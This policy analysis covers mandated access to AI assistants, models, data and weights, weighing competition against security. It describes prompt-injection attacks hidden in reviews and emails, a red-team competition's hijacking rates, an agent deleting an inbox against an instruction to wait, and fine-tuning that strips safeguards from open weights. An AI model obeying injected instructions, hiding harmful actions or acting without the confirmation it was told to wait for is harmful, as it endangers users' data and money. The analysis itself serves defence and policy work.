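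A single malicious review could also reach many users, because every assistant that reads the page receives the same instructions. A mix of assistants would limit the damage compared with a monoculture, although some attacks work across models.

An assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. Apple cites a case from February 2026 in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta. The director had told it to wait for confirmation, but the agent lost track of that instruction.

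### How often the attacks work

The best measurements come from a public competition described in a March 2026 study that Apple cites, by Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues. The researchers came from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material such as emails, documents and code. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal it in its reply to the user.

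All 13 models failed some of the time. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore faces the same risk as its rivals, and it did worst on this test. Anthropic and Google have since replaced these 2025 models, so the rates may not describe the assistants that will use Android in 2027.

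These are rates per attempt by people who were trying hard, so they do not mean that 8.5% of users would suffer an attack. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt were independent, they would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 attempts at the higher rate and 139 at the lower one. They can also test an instruction privately and publish it only once it works, so the success rate against real users could be much higher than in the competition.

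Another study cited by Apple found that 17 of 18 models were vulnerable to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions are part of the request itself. This result measures the share of models broken rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, so it is not comparable with the competition's rates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

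This evidence weakens any argument for trusting Gemini and excluding rival assistants. It also supports testing assistants before they get powerful permissions, because the worst model in the competition was 17 times as easy to hijack as the best.

### Consent and certification

The first safeguard is consent. Users choose which assistants to install and which features each may use. For some features, the other apps must also agree to share their data or offer tasks.

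Consent works reasonably well when people understand what they are approving, such as letting an assistant read a shopping list. Users find it much harder to judge what could happen when the assistant combines that permission with five others, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Consent protects even less against prompt injection, because the instructions come from someone the user never agreed to trust, such as a stranger who wrote a review that the assistant reads.

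Google may therefore restrict five of the 11 features to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. The five are central app data, context-aware intelligence and the three action features. Alba Ribera Martínez's analysis for Wolters Kluwer describes three kinds of condition. An assistant must reason well enough to act on a user's wishes by itself, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection. Its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant against them. Google may not add commercial requirements. Services that are not AI assistants can apply for the same features through a separate process.

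Google must publish draft terms for the programme by 1 February 2027 so that the Commission and other companies can comment. It must publish the final terms by 1 May, accept applications from that day, and assess each one within four weeks. A company that applied on 1 May could therefore have its certificate by the end of the month, two months before the deadline for the features.

Four weeks should be enough to run a standard set of attacks, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results. A harder problem is that AI companies often replace the model behind an assistant, and the new model may resist attacks better or worse than the one that passed. Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's driver had a similar gap, because it did not cover data files released later. Certification would protect users better if a major model change required at least a short new test.

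Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant's practices could cause severe and immediate harm to users. It can also revoke a certificate, and a developer can appeal to a body that Google appoints. Suspension lets Google act within hours during an attack. But the suspension standard seems to fit a malicious assistant better than a vulnerable one, because it refers to practices the assistant has been engaging in. A legitimate assistant with a newly discovered weakness might not meet that standard until someone had exploited it.

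The other six features have no certification, and Google may not limit them to approved companies. It can still use the Act's integrity exception, for instance to make every assistant show a warning light while it records.

### From the April draft to the July decision

The European Commission published draft measures for comment on 27 April 2026. Its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* asked whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing and whether the timetable was realistic. It did not ask specifically about security, but respondents raised it.

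| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive features | Open to any app with the user's consent, according to Apple | Google may require certification for five features |
| Suggestions made unasked | Any app could contribute to Google's own suggestions, and rivals could build their own | Rivals can build their own, if certified |
| Deadline | Early 2027 | August 2027, or August 2028 for simultaneous hotwords |
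| Technical route | Specific APIs for several features | For some of them, any route that gives rivals the same ability |
| Public progress reports | A public version of every report | A public version of the final report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks |

The most important change in the July decision is certification. Apple had complained that the draft relied almost entirely on consent and gave Google no effective way to vet the apps that would control other apps. Certification addresses that complaint for the action features and for most stored data. Google's executives, who had spent months in technical meetings with the Commission, acknowledged that the text had improved. The Commission says only that it took comments into account, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded it.

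The later deadline also helps security, since Google now has several more months to build and test the interfaces. The looser technical wording could help security too, but it could make compliance harder to check. The draft, for example, required Google to create or open an API through which a rival could register the sound of its hotword. Google must now let rivals register the sound, but it can choose how. It can therefore pick a safer design, or replace a flawed one without asking the Commission to rewrite the order. Ribera Martínez objects that outsiders can inspect and test a documented API, whereas the Commission will have to find out by experiment whether another arrangement treats rivals as well as Gemini, which takes time and staff.

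The cut in public reporting has no obvious security benefit, because Google could have left sensitive details out of the public versions. With fewer reports, rivals and independent researchers are less likely to notice problems while Google can still fix them easily.

### The gaps Google sees

Kleidermacher and Liderman object most strongly to the treatment of live sensor data. They say the order requires that any unvetted app be able to get continuous, hidden access to the microphone and the screen, which is what spyware makers want. It seems odd that an assistant may need a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to see everything on it.

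"Hidden" may be an exaggeration, because the decision gives rivals sensor data on the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google's own services. If Android shows an indicator whenever Gemini is listening, it can show one for every assistant. The Commission may also have thought live data less dangerous than the power to act, and ordinary apps can already use the microphone and camera with the user's permission. But an app that streams the screen all day can collect messages, passwords and bank details without taking any action in another app. It would have been more sensible to require certification for continuous screen access and let users decide whether to allow brief access.

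Google's executives also say that the decision requires Google to offer users a way around certification, so that any app could get powers such as screen automation. The Commission's guide does not mention this route. A researcher might reasonably want to test an uncertified assistant, or a hobbyist to build one. But a scammer on the phone could talk a frightened person through the steps, much as scammers already persuade people to approve bank transfers.

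The danger of the bypass will depend on how it works. A single warning screen would do little, because the scammer can tell the victim to ignore it. A day's delay would give the victim time to think or to ask someone else, and would barely inconvenience a hobbyist. The decision forbids unnecessary friction for rivals' users, but a delay only for uncertified apps seems easy to justify as a way to protect the phone's integrity. Google and the Commission could settle this before August 2027.

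Google's executives also object to outside certifiers, which they say could admit an assistant "without any oversight" by Google or the phone's manufacturer. Ribera Martínez writes that Google approves those certifiers and can revoke any certificate. Both accounts may be accurate, because Google may still have no say in a certifier's decision on a particular application. Google's remaining objection is that it could act only after an assistant had been admitted, which is fair but much narrower than "without any oversight" suggests.

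Twelve outside specialists signed the executives' statement. Several work for companies that test or certify products and might gain from a stricter programme, though that does not make them wrong about the risks. One of these companies, DEKRA, sees a conflict between the Android order, which enlarges the product's attack surface, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to limit it. The conflict is real but not absolute, because every new function adds some attack surface, including Gemini's. The Act's requirement is better understood as a reason to build each interface as narrowly as its purpose allows.

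Google complains in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps will get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers do now. Certification can replace that vetting for five features, but the complaint is valid for live sensor data.

### Apple's alternative

The decision does not apply to Apple, but Apple had a strong reason to oppose the draft because the Commission could later impose similar duties on the iPhone. Apple argued in its response that an operating system should give each app only the data it needs for the task at hand, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Apple would apply this principle through a trusted agent inside the operating system, like the intermediary in the Siri AI dispute. The agent would check that each request from a rival assistant matched what the user wanted before carrying it out.

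In the grocery example, the rival assistant might receive the shopping list but never see the rest of the screen. An attacker who hid instructions in a review could then steal less data. This is an advantage over screen automation, and the approach isn't specific to Apple's phones.

The trusted agent would have to interpret requests and private data, so an attacker could try to inject instructions into it too. Because every assistant would depend on it, it would also be a single point of failure. The platform owner would see what rivals' users asked for, and could make a rival's assistant seem worse by carrying out its requests slowly or badly.

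Apple also argues that if every gatekeeper must open its system in the same way, customers can no longer choose between a more open phone and a more controlled one. That choice has some value, especially to people who don't want to manage permissions. But an Android owner who wants a controlled phone can still leave Gemini as the only assistant. The order removes that option only if the bypass is so insecure that an uncertified or badly certified app can harm people who never meant to install it.

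### Google as the judge of its rivals

Ribera Martínez, by contrast, criticizes the order for leaving Google too much control. Google competes with the companies it will certify, and the five features it can withhold are nearly all the ones that make an assistant useful. A rival assistant may respond to its own hotword in August 2027, but it cannot shop for the user until Google certifies it.

The conditions also leave Google plenty of room for judgment. Nobody can measure "advanced reasoning capabilities" the way one can check whether an API returns the right data. An assistant's resistance to attack is easier to measure, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition shows, but the result depends on which attacks testers try and how many failures they accept. If Google set the pass mark just above a competitor's score, the competitor would find it hard to prove that the choice was unfair.

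Ribera Martínez sees a contradiction with the Apple decision of March 2025, which ruled out distrust as a reason for restrictions. Judging whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities looks a lot like judging whether to trust it. She thinks the Commission most likely considers AI agents a different kind of risk from watches and headphones. That view would be defensible, since AI agents, unlike watches, can buy things, but the Commission will need to explain it if Apple asks for similar powers over assistants on the iPhone.

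Suspension raises the same concern. Google would decide whether its evidence against a rival was strong enough, and the order does not set a standard. Ribera Martínez notes that Play Protect, Google's system for disabling harmful Android apps, has a record of false alarms. A mistaken suspension of a few days could lead users to switch to Gemini permanently.

Public regulators do the vetting in European open banking, but no public body yet has comparable experience of testing AI assistants. Creating one would probably have taken longer than the Commission was willing to wait. Google knows Android and its attackers better than anyone else, so it is reasonable to use that knowledge as long as others can check the result.

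Outside certifiers are a partial check on Google, although a laboratory that depends on Google's approval may hesitate to disagree with it. The Commission also requires the conditions to be objective and non-discriminatory, which ought to rule out a standard that Gemini could not meet. Google could add to these checks by publishing the tests and the pass mark and by having the same laboratory test Gemini. The draft terms, due in February 2027, will show how much of this Google intends to do, and rivals will have about three months to object before the terms become final.

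### The risk without an order

Google was already giving Gemini these abilities, so the order did not create the danger that a hijacked assistant might misuse a phone. The order adds assistants from other developers, some of whom will be worse at security than Google and a few of whom may be dishonest. But an attack on Gemini will reach a smaller share of Android users if many of them switch.

Some of the added access may also replace a riskier kind. Android's long-standing accessibility interface, designed for people with disabilities, lets an app read other apps' screens and press their buttons. The banking trojan SharkBot used it to intercept login codes and fill in fraudulent transfers. An assistant that cannot get official access has a reason to ask for the same permission. If it switched to screen automation in a separate window, with a certificate that Google could revoke, its users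 would probably be safer. As with screen scraping in banking, the benefit depends on whether the older method is shut off, and Google cannot shut off the accessibility interface completely because disabled users need it.

### Google's appeal

Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it had challenged the decision. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reported that Google had taken the case to the EU's General Court, along with a challenge to a decision on search data from the same day. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). Most of the detail in Google's public statement concerned search data. On Android, Google repeated that the system was already open, as Euronews'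 *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) also reported.

The General Court had not ruled by early December 2026. An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the judges order a suspension, and such cases usually take years. Google will therefore probably have to publish its draft certification terms, certify the first rivals and release Android 18 before it learns whether the order was lawful. If the court then annulled the decision, Google could withdraw access from assistants that people were already using to run their phones.

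## Mandated access to hosted AI models and online services

The Android order covers the phone, but AI assistants also depend on online services. Most assistants send the user's request to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers through an API. They also look up recent information on the web and act on shopping sites and messaging services that other companies own. A regulator could require access to each of these, but so far the law has required much more access to data than to models.

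| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sell rivals the use of a hosted model | No specific duty, though the general ban on abuse of dominance could apply | No specific duty, and companies may usually choose their customers |
| Admit outside AI assistants to a platform | The Android order and a temporary order on WhatsApp | No general duty, and Amazon has so far failed to keep an agent out under anti-hacking law |
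| Share data with AI competitors | Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 | A court has ordered Google to share some search data, and Google has appealed |

### Google's search data in Europe

Google improves its search engine by recording which results people click, and no competitor sees nearly as many searches. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data on what users search for, which results they see and what they do with them. Google may charge for the data but must anonymise it before sharing it.

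Google's first attempt to share search data attracted one licensee, which took only a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, an account of the European Commission's reasoning. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule protected privacy but removed at least 90% of distinct queries, including the rare ones that a small search engine most needs.

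On 16 July 2026, the day of the Android order, the Commission issued a second decision specifying what data Google must share. Google is challenging that decision in court too. Providers of AI chatbots that search the web can now apply for the data. Google had argued that these chatbots were virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search component finds, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does, even if a language model then writes the answer. Recipients may use the data to improve their search services, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

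To anonymise the data, Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times. It also drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and bank account numbers. Google's old test applied to the whole query, but the new one applies to its parts, so an unusual combination of common words can stay in the data. Google also has to make location, device and language details vague enough that each user shares them with a group of at least 1,000.

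As a final safeguard, contracts require recipients to keep the data separate from their other data and forbid them to pass it on or try to identify anyone, according to the European Commission. An independent auditor checks the recipients' safeguards before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

Google objected that a contract cannot make up for data that still identifies people, and that nobody could reliably detect a recipient that broke the rules. In April it said its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries in the draft scheme to named users. The Commission then revised the scheme, and both sides tested it. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* judged the draft's method better than Google's but still vulnerable in some ways.

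The Commission does not claim that the technical steps remove all risk. It considers the remaining risk too high if an attacker has a significant chance of finding a particular person's searches or identifying who made a randomly chosen search, or if simple methods could identify many users. Below that level, it relies on contracts and audits, which will deter an established company but cannot recover data that a careless employee has leaked.

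Google can refuse some applicants before sharing anything. The European Commission describes this as a right to assess whether a recipient poses serious cybersecurity and data protection risks, but the full decision gives Google less discretion than that. Google may reject a company controlled by a country that poses such risks. One sign of risk is a law that requires companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to be exploiting them. A law of this kind led Microsoft to share less information with its Chinese security partners. Google may also reject companies that are under EU sanctions, too small, too new, or unable to protect data sent outside Europe. For other dangers to public security, it must ask the Commission for an exemption.

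The auditor assesses the applicant's own defences. Google can still exclude a company that a hostile government controls, but it does not judge a rival's security. This is a better arrangement than the one for Android, where Google will set the certification terms for assistants that compete with Gemini.

The Commission also dropped a requirement to deliver the data through an API, which Google had warned could give attackers a path back into its systems. Google may now use the delivery method it uses internally, as far as feasible. A recipient who gets the data as a file can still leak it, but has no new connection to Google's computers to attack.

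### The American search remedy

In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered the company to share part of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. An applicant has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search, and pose no risk to US national security. A technical committee recommends the standards, and the government plaintiffs approve them and decide who qualifies.

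The American order therefore gives public authorities more control over admission than the European one, under which Google checks eligibility and auditors check security. It also limits the index data to a single snapshot, while European recipients will get daily batches of search data for up to five years. A single snapshot exposes less data to leaks and loses value as the web changes, which also makes it less useful to competitors.

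Google appealed in January 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, written after the European decision of July 2026, still described the American courts as working on similar remedies.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

People could message other companies' AI assistants on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to connect their own systems to the service. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced a ban on general-purpose assistants from other companies. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. In March Meta allowed rivals back for a fee that the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban.

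On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October. The order lasts while the Commission investigates whether Meta abused a dominant position (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026), and expires in June 2029 at the latest (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for.

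The Commission has since published the full text of its interim order. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban. An outside assistant on this API receives the messages users send to it, so it has far less power than one that reads the screen or operates other apps. If the problem was the volume of messages, Meta could have limited how many each company sent or charged companies the cost of carrying them.

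The order could cause a security problem later because it holds Meta to its old terms. If criminals found a new way to abuse chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta might need the Commission's agreement before adding a condition for access. An order that may last three years should allow new safeguards that apply equally to Meta AI.

The order may not survive a court challenge. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* argues that the case will depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive, and notes that a court suspended a similar interim order in 2001. The Commission can respond by citing the Android Auto ruling, which relaxed the requirement of need for platforms that the owner built for outsiders to use, and the Commission describes the WhatsApp interface in much the same way.

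### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon, which has AI agents of its own, told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its shop. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon's main complaint was that Comet did not send a label identifying its agent to websites. Amazon could have used the label to block the agent. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

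Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but an appeals court put the order on hold, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

The appeals court then cancelled the order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) relies on how the assistant works. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

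Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court.

The ruling does not mandate access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. Amazon can also still try to detect and block agents. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026), the court found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing but might rule differently on a more autonomous agent, or on one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly.

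That distinction could push developers towards a worse design, because the ruling gives more legal protection to agents that run inside the user's browser. To a website, such an agent can look just like the user, as screen scrapers did to banks. An agent that connects from its developer's servers is easier to recognise, and to block if it misbehaves.

One possible compromise, modeled on open banking, would require agents to identify themselves and bar websites from blocking them merely for competing. Neither requirement works well without the other. If agents had to identify themselves but Amazon could still refuse them all, honest developers would lose access and dishonest ones would disguise their agents.

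### What a model provider controls

AI assistants act on services such as WhatsApp and Amazon, whereas a duty to supply a hosted model would cover the model an assistant uses to reason. No competition authority appears to have imposed such a duty, and it exists mainly as a proposal. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, for example, have argued for non-discrimination rules like those for public utilities.

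Existing EU law might already require AI providers to give rivals access to their models in some cases. The Android Auto ruling could help a rival that had lost access to a model API, because providers built these APIs for outsiders to use. But the rival would first have to show that the provider was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell models of similar strength.

A rival would send requests to the model without running code on the provider's machines, so the main danger is that a mandate would weaken the provider's controls over misuse. The provider can check who a customer is before granting access and screen each request and answer for dangerous content, often with smaller AI models. It can also keep logs, limit the number of requests and cut a customer off.

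| Control | How a duty to supply could weaken it | How the duty could preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A rival resells access to people the provider cannot identify | The rival checks its users and sends an anonymous identifier for each |
| Filters | A rival demands a version without them | The same filters apply to the same use, including the provider's own products |
| Logs | A rival refuses to let a competitor read its customers' requests | A separate safety team or an outside auditor reads them |
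| Rate limits | A rival demands enough volume to copy the model | Limits follow ordinary use, and customers can apply for more |
| Cut-off | The provider must prove its case before acting | The provider can suspend access at once, subject to a quick review |

Reselling is the hardest of these problems. If a rival builds a chatbot on the model, millions of people may reach the provider through one account. The provider sees only the rival's name on each request, just as telephone networks saw only the operator that had leased out its address. If the provider finds someone planning an attack, it may have to either cut off the whole chatbot or leave the attacker connected. OpenAI already encourages developers to send an anonymous identifier for each user so that it can act against one person.

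Parity would also be awkward to apply to a new model. Providers often use a model internally before they sell it, partly to test it. If rivals had a right to everything the provider's own teams used, they could demand the model before safety tests were complete. A workable duty would start when the provider puts the model into its own commercial products.

### Refusals so far

Some providers have restricted access for openly commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. Reports had said that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access to Claude after another company bought it in July.

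In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tool. OpenAI replied that comparing rival systems was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety tests.

A refusal in 2026 was much more closely connected to security. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Someone who can find such flaws can also exploit them, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to about a dozen large companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 others that maintain important software.

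In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the largest American labs forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might produce. To catch such copying, the provider would have to notice what the accounts had in common, which requires logs and identity checks.

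Anthropic argued that a copied model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This worry is legitimate, but the ban on copying also protects Anthropic's investment and covers copying that would not endanger anyone. A regulator does not have to choose between the two concerns, because a mandate can include a ban on copying, as the European search order already does.

### Telling a safety refusal from an anticompetitive one

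A regulator could start by checking who else the provider refused. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most of its paying customers, few of whom compete with it, but gave it to its competitors Google and Microsoft. That fits a security motive better than a plan to weaken rivals, although Google is also a large investor in Anthropic. The restriction on Windsurf affected one customer just as a competitor was about to buy it, though no new danger had appeared.

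Two of the tests for Apple's security claims also apply here. A provider that sincerely fears anonymous users should accept a rival that verifies its users' identities, and its own products should not offer the public an ability it calls too dangerous to sell to others.

Competition authorities cannot easily judge whether a model is dangerous, but other public bodies can. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company's network that no earlier model had finished. This is good evidence for restricting the model because it does not depend on Anthropic's own claims. A regulator would still have to examine separately which companies should have received access.

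### Defenders without the tools

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got the model at the start, and many of their smaller competitors did not. If a restricted model makes a security product much better, customers will move to the companies that have it. Restricting a model to protect the public could therefore make more organisations depend on the same few vendors.

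Organisations excluded from a restricted release also need to defend themselves. When Microsoft uses a powerful model to fix Windows, every Windows customer benefits. But the few large companies with access will not examine the booking system that a hospital wrote for itself. An attacker with a similar model might, and other developers usually reach the same abilities before long. Restricted release gives defenders time to prepare, but those outside the programme cannot make full use of it.

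OpenAI has tried a broader approach. In February 2026 it began a programme that lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work with fewer refusals. In April it said it was extending the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. This reaches more of the people who need help, but it also creates more accounts for attackers to steal. A stolen account is less useful if the provider requires stricter checks for the strongest abilities and monitors how customers use them.

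A mandate could improve such programmes without opening them to everyone. It could require published criteria, decisions within a few weeks and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. A small security firm that met the same standard as CrowdStrike would then get access to the same model.

A general duty to supply rivals would give companies less reason to build or buy another model, because they could rent the best one. If most assistants ran on one provider's model, users would see competing products, but all of them would stop working when that model failed. Sharing search data carries less of this risk, because it helps competitors build search engines that keep running when Google's does not.

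### A common connector for agents

Agents also need a way to use other companies' services. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and service, so five agents and 20 services would need 100 connections. With a shared standard, each agent and service would need to implement it only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is such a standard. The owner of a service, such as a calendar, runs a program called an MCP server that lists what an agent may do, such as find a free hour or add a meeting. The agent reads the list, picks an action and sends the details, and the server carries it out. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025 without an access mandate. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, so it no longer belongs to one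 of their competitors.

MCP makes it easier for newcomers to compete, because a new assistant can use thousands of existing servers at launch. Like App Functions on Android, it can also make access safer, because a shop can let agents fill a basket without exposing the rest of the customer's account.

But many products may share the same code for connecting to it. In July 2025 JFrog, a software security company, disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a free program that connects AI applications on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the computer of any user who connected to it. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times. Its maintainer released a fix, but each copy remained vulnerable until someone updated it.

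The flaw was in one helper, not in MCP itself, so it didn't affect applications that connected in another way. A mistake in the standard would be worse, because every product that followed it correctly would have the same weakness. A regulator that wants agents to have access should therefore specify what the agents must be able to do, as parts of the Android order do, and leave companies free to use different code and to replace it quickly. If an order named one connector, a company could breach the order by switching that connector off during an attack.

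## Mandated access to model weights

A duty to supply a hosted model would leave the model on its provider's computers. A more drastic duty would require the developer to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run, alter and copy the model without the developer's help.

As of 5 December 2026, no law or order appears to require a developer to give competitors the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The closest measures have other aims. Draft EU rules would let the European Commission inspect weights as a regulator enforcing the AI Act (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, 2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source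 AI race*, 2026), but it would not require developers to publish weights.

Other American policy has restricted release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, temporarily forcing them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Ten days earlier, an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. A competition order could therefore require a developer to release weights that a security order bars it from releasing.

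### Proposals to compel access

Under the essential facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share an input that competitors cannot do without. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) compares access to general-purpose AI models with access to electricity. It suggests that the doctrine could apply when a model's owner also competes with the companies that build on it.

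The usual American test for the essential facilities doctrine, which *ICANN and Antitrust* traces to a case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, requires that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused access, and that providing access was feasible. An AI developer would probably raise security under the last condition. But the Supreme Court said in *Trinko*, a 2004 case about a telephone company's duties under the same 1996 law that required carriers to interconnect, that it had never recognised the doctrine. *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal* (Abrams, 2025) reads the ruling as leaving some disputes over access to regulators. In the United States, a duty to share weights is therefore more likely to come from Congress than from a judge.

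European courts have ordered dominant companies to license their intellectual property only in exceptional circumstances. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, argues for a strict standard for mandating access to these models because companies are still competing to create the market and need a reason to invest. Under that standard, a rival with a workable alternative would have no claim. The Android Auto ruling, which covers platforms built for other companies to use, would do little to help a rival seeking weights that the developer has kept secret.

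Zapata Sevilla also expects access disputes to arise mainly over broad frontier models, because less capable ones have more competitors. The doctrine would then apply most readily to the models most dangerous to release.

Compulsory licensing has a long history as an antitrust remedy. In 1956 AT&T settled a case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the settlement increased innovation by other companies, mostly outside telephone equipment, where AT&T's own group still shut competitors out. The precedent is encouraging for competition but offers little evidence about security, because licensing a patent reveals nothing that isn't already public, while licensing model weights means sharing a secret.

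No competition authority appears to have sought the release of frontier weights as a remedy. The more detailed proposals cover only access to models as a service. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose forbidding model providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar users in price, speed or quality, and would count the provider's own products among those users. This would address many complaints about exclusion without creating another copy of the model.

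Any of these duties could also reduce investment. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that some market power may help AI innovation, since the prospect of profit funds research. Companies spend heavily on models whose weights they then publish, so developers can fund a model without keeping its weights secret. But Chinese developers do this at a loss and with state support, according to the two House committees that investigated them.

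### What an owner loses with a copy

A bank can cancel an app's token, and a model provider can cut off a customer, only because each request must go through the owner's system. A company that holds the weights can run the model without the provider's system, so the provider cannot cut it off in this way.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. A criminal can run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't see the requests or the answers. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each holder decides whether to install it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw has no reason to do so. CrowdStrike's customers, by contrast,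 wanted to remove the faulty file from their computers and eventually did.

The same permanence protects honest users, because a provider cannot break their copy with a faulty update or retire it when a new version comes out. Under a mandate that covers weights, the provider loses the ability to repair copies centrally, but its failures also do not disable them.

### How durable the safeguards are

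Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They add filters and monitoring to hosted models, but they cannot force someone who runs the weights to keep either. The trained refusals remain, but that person can weaken them by training the model further (fine-tuning). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

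Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reviews fifteen such defences and explains why they erode as training continues. The attacker decides how much training to do, so a defence that survives a short attempt may fail against a longer one. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, so testing only the original model may overstate the safety of the versions people use.

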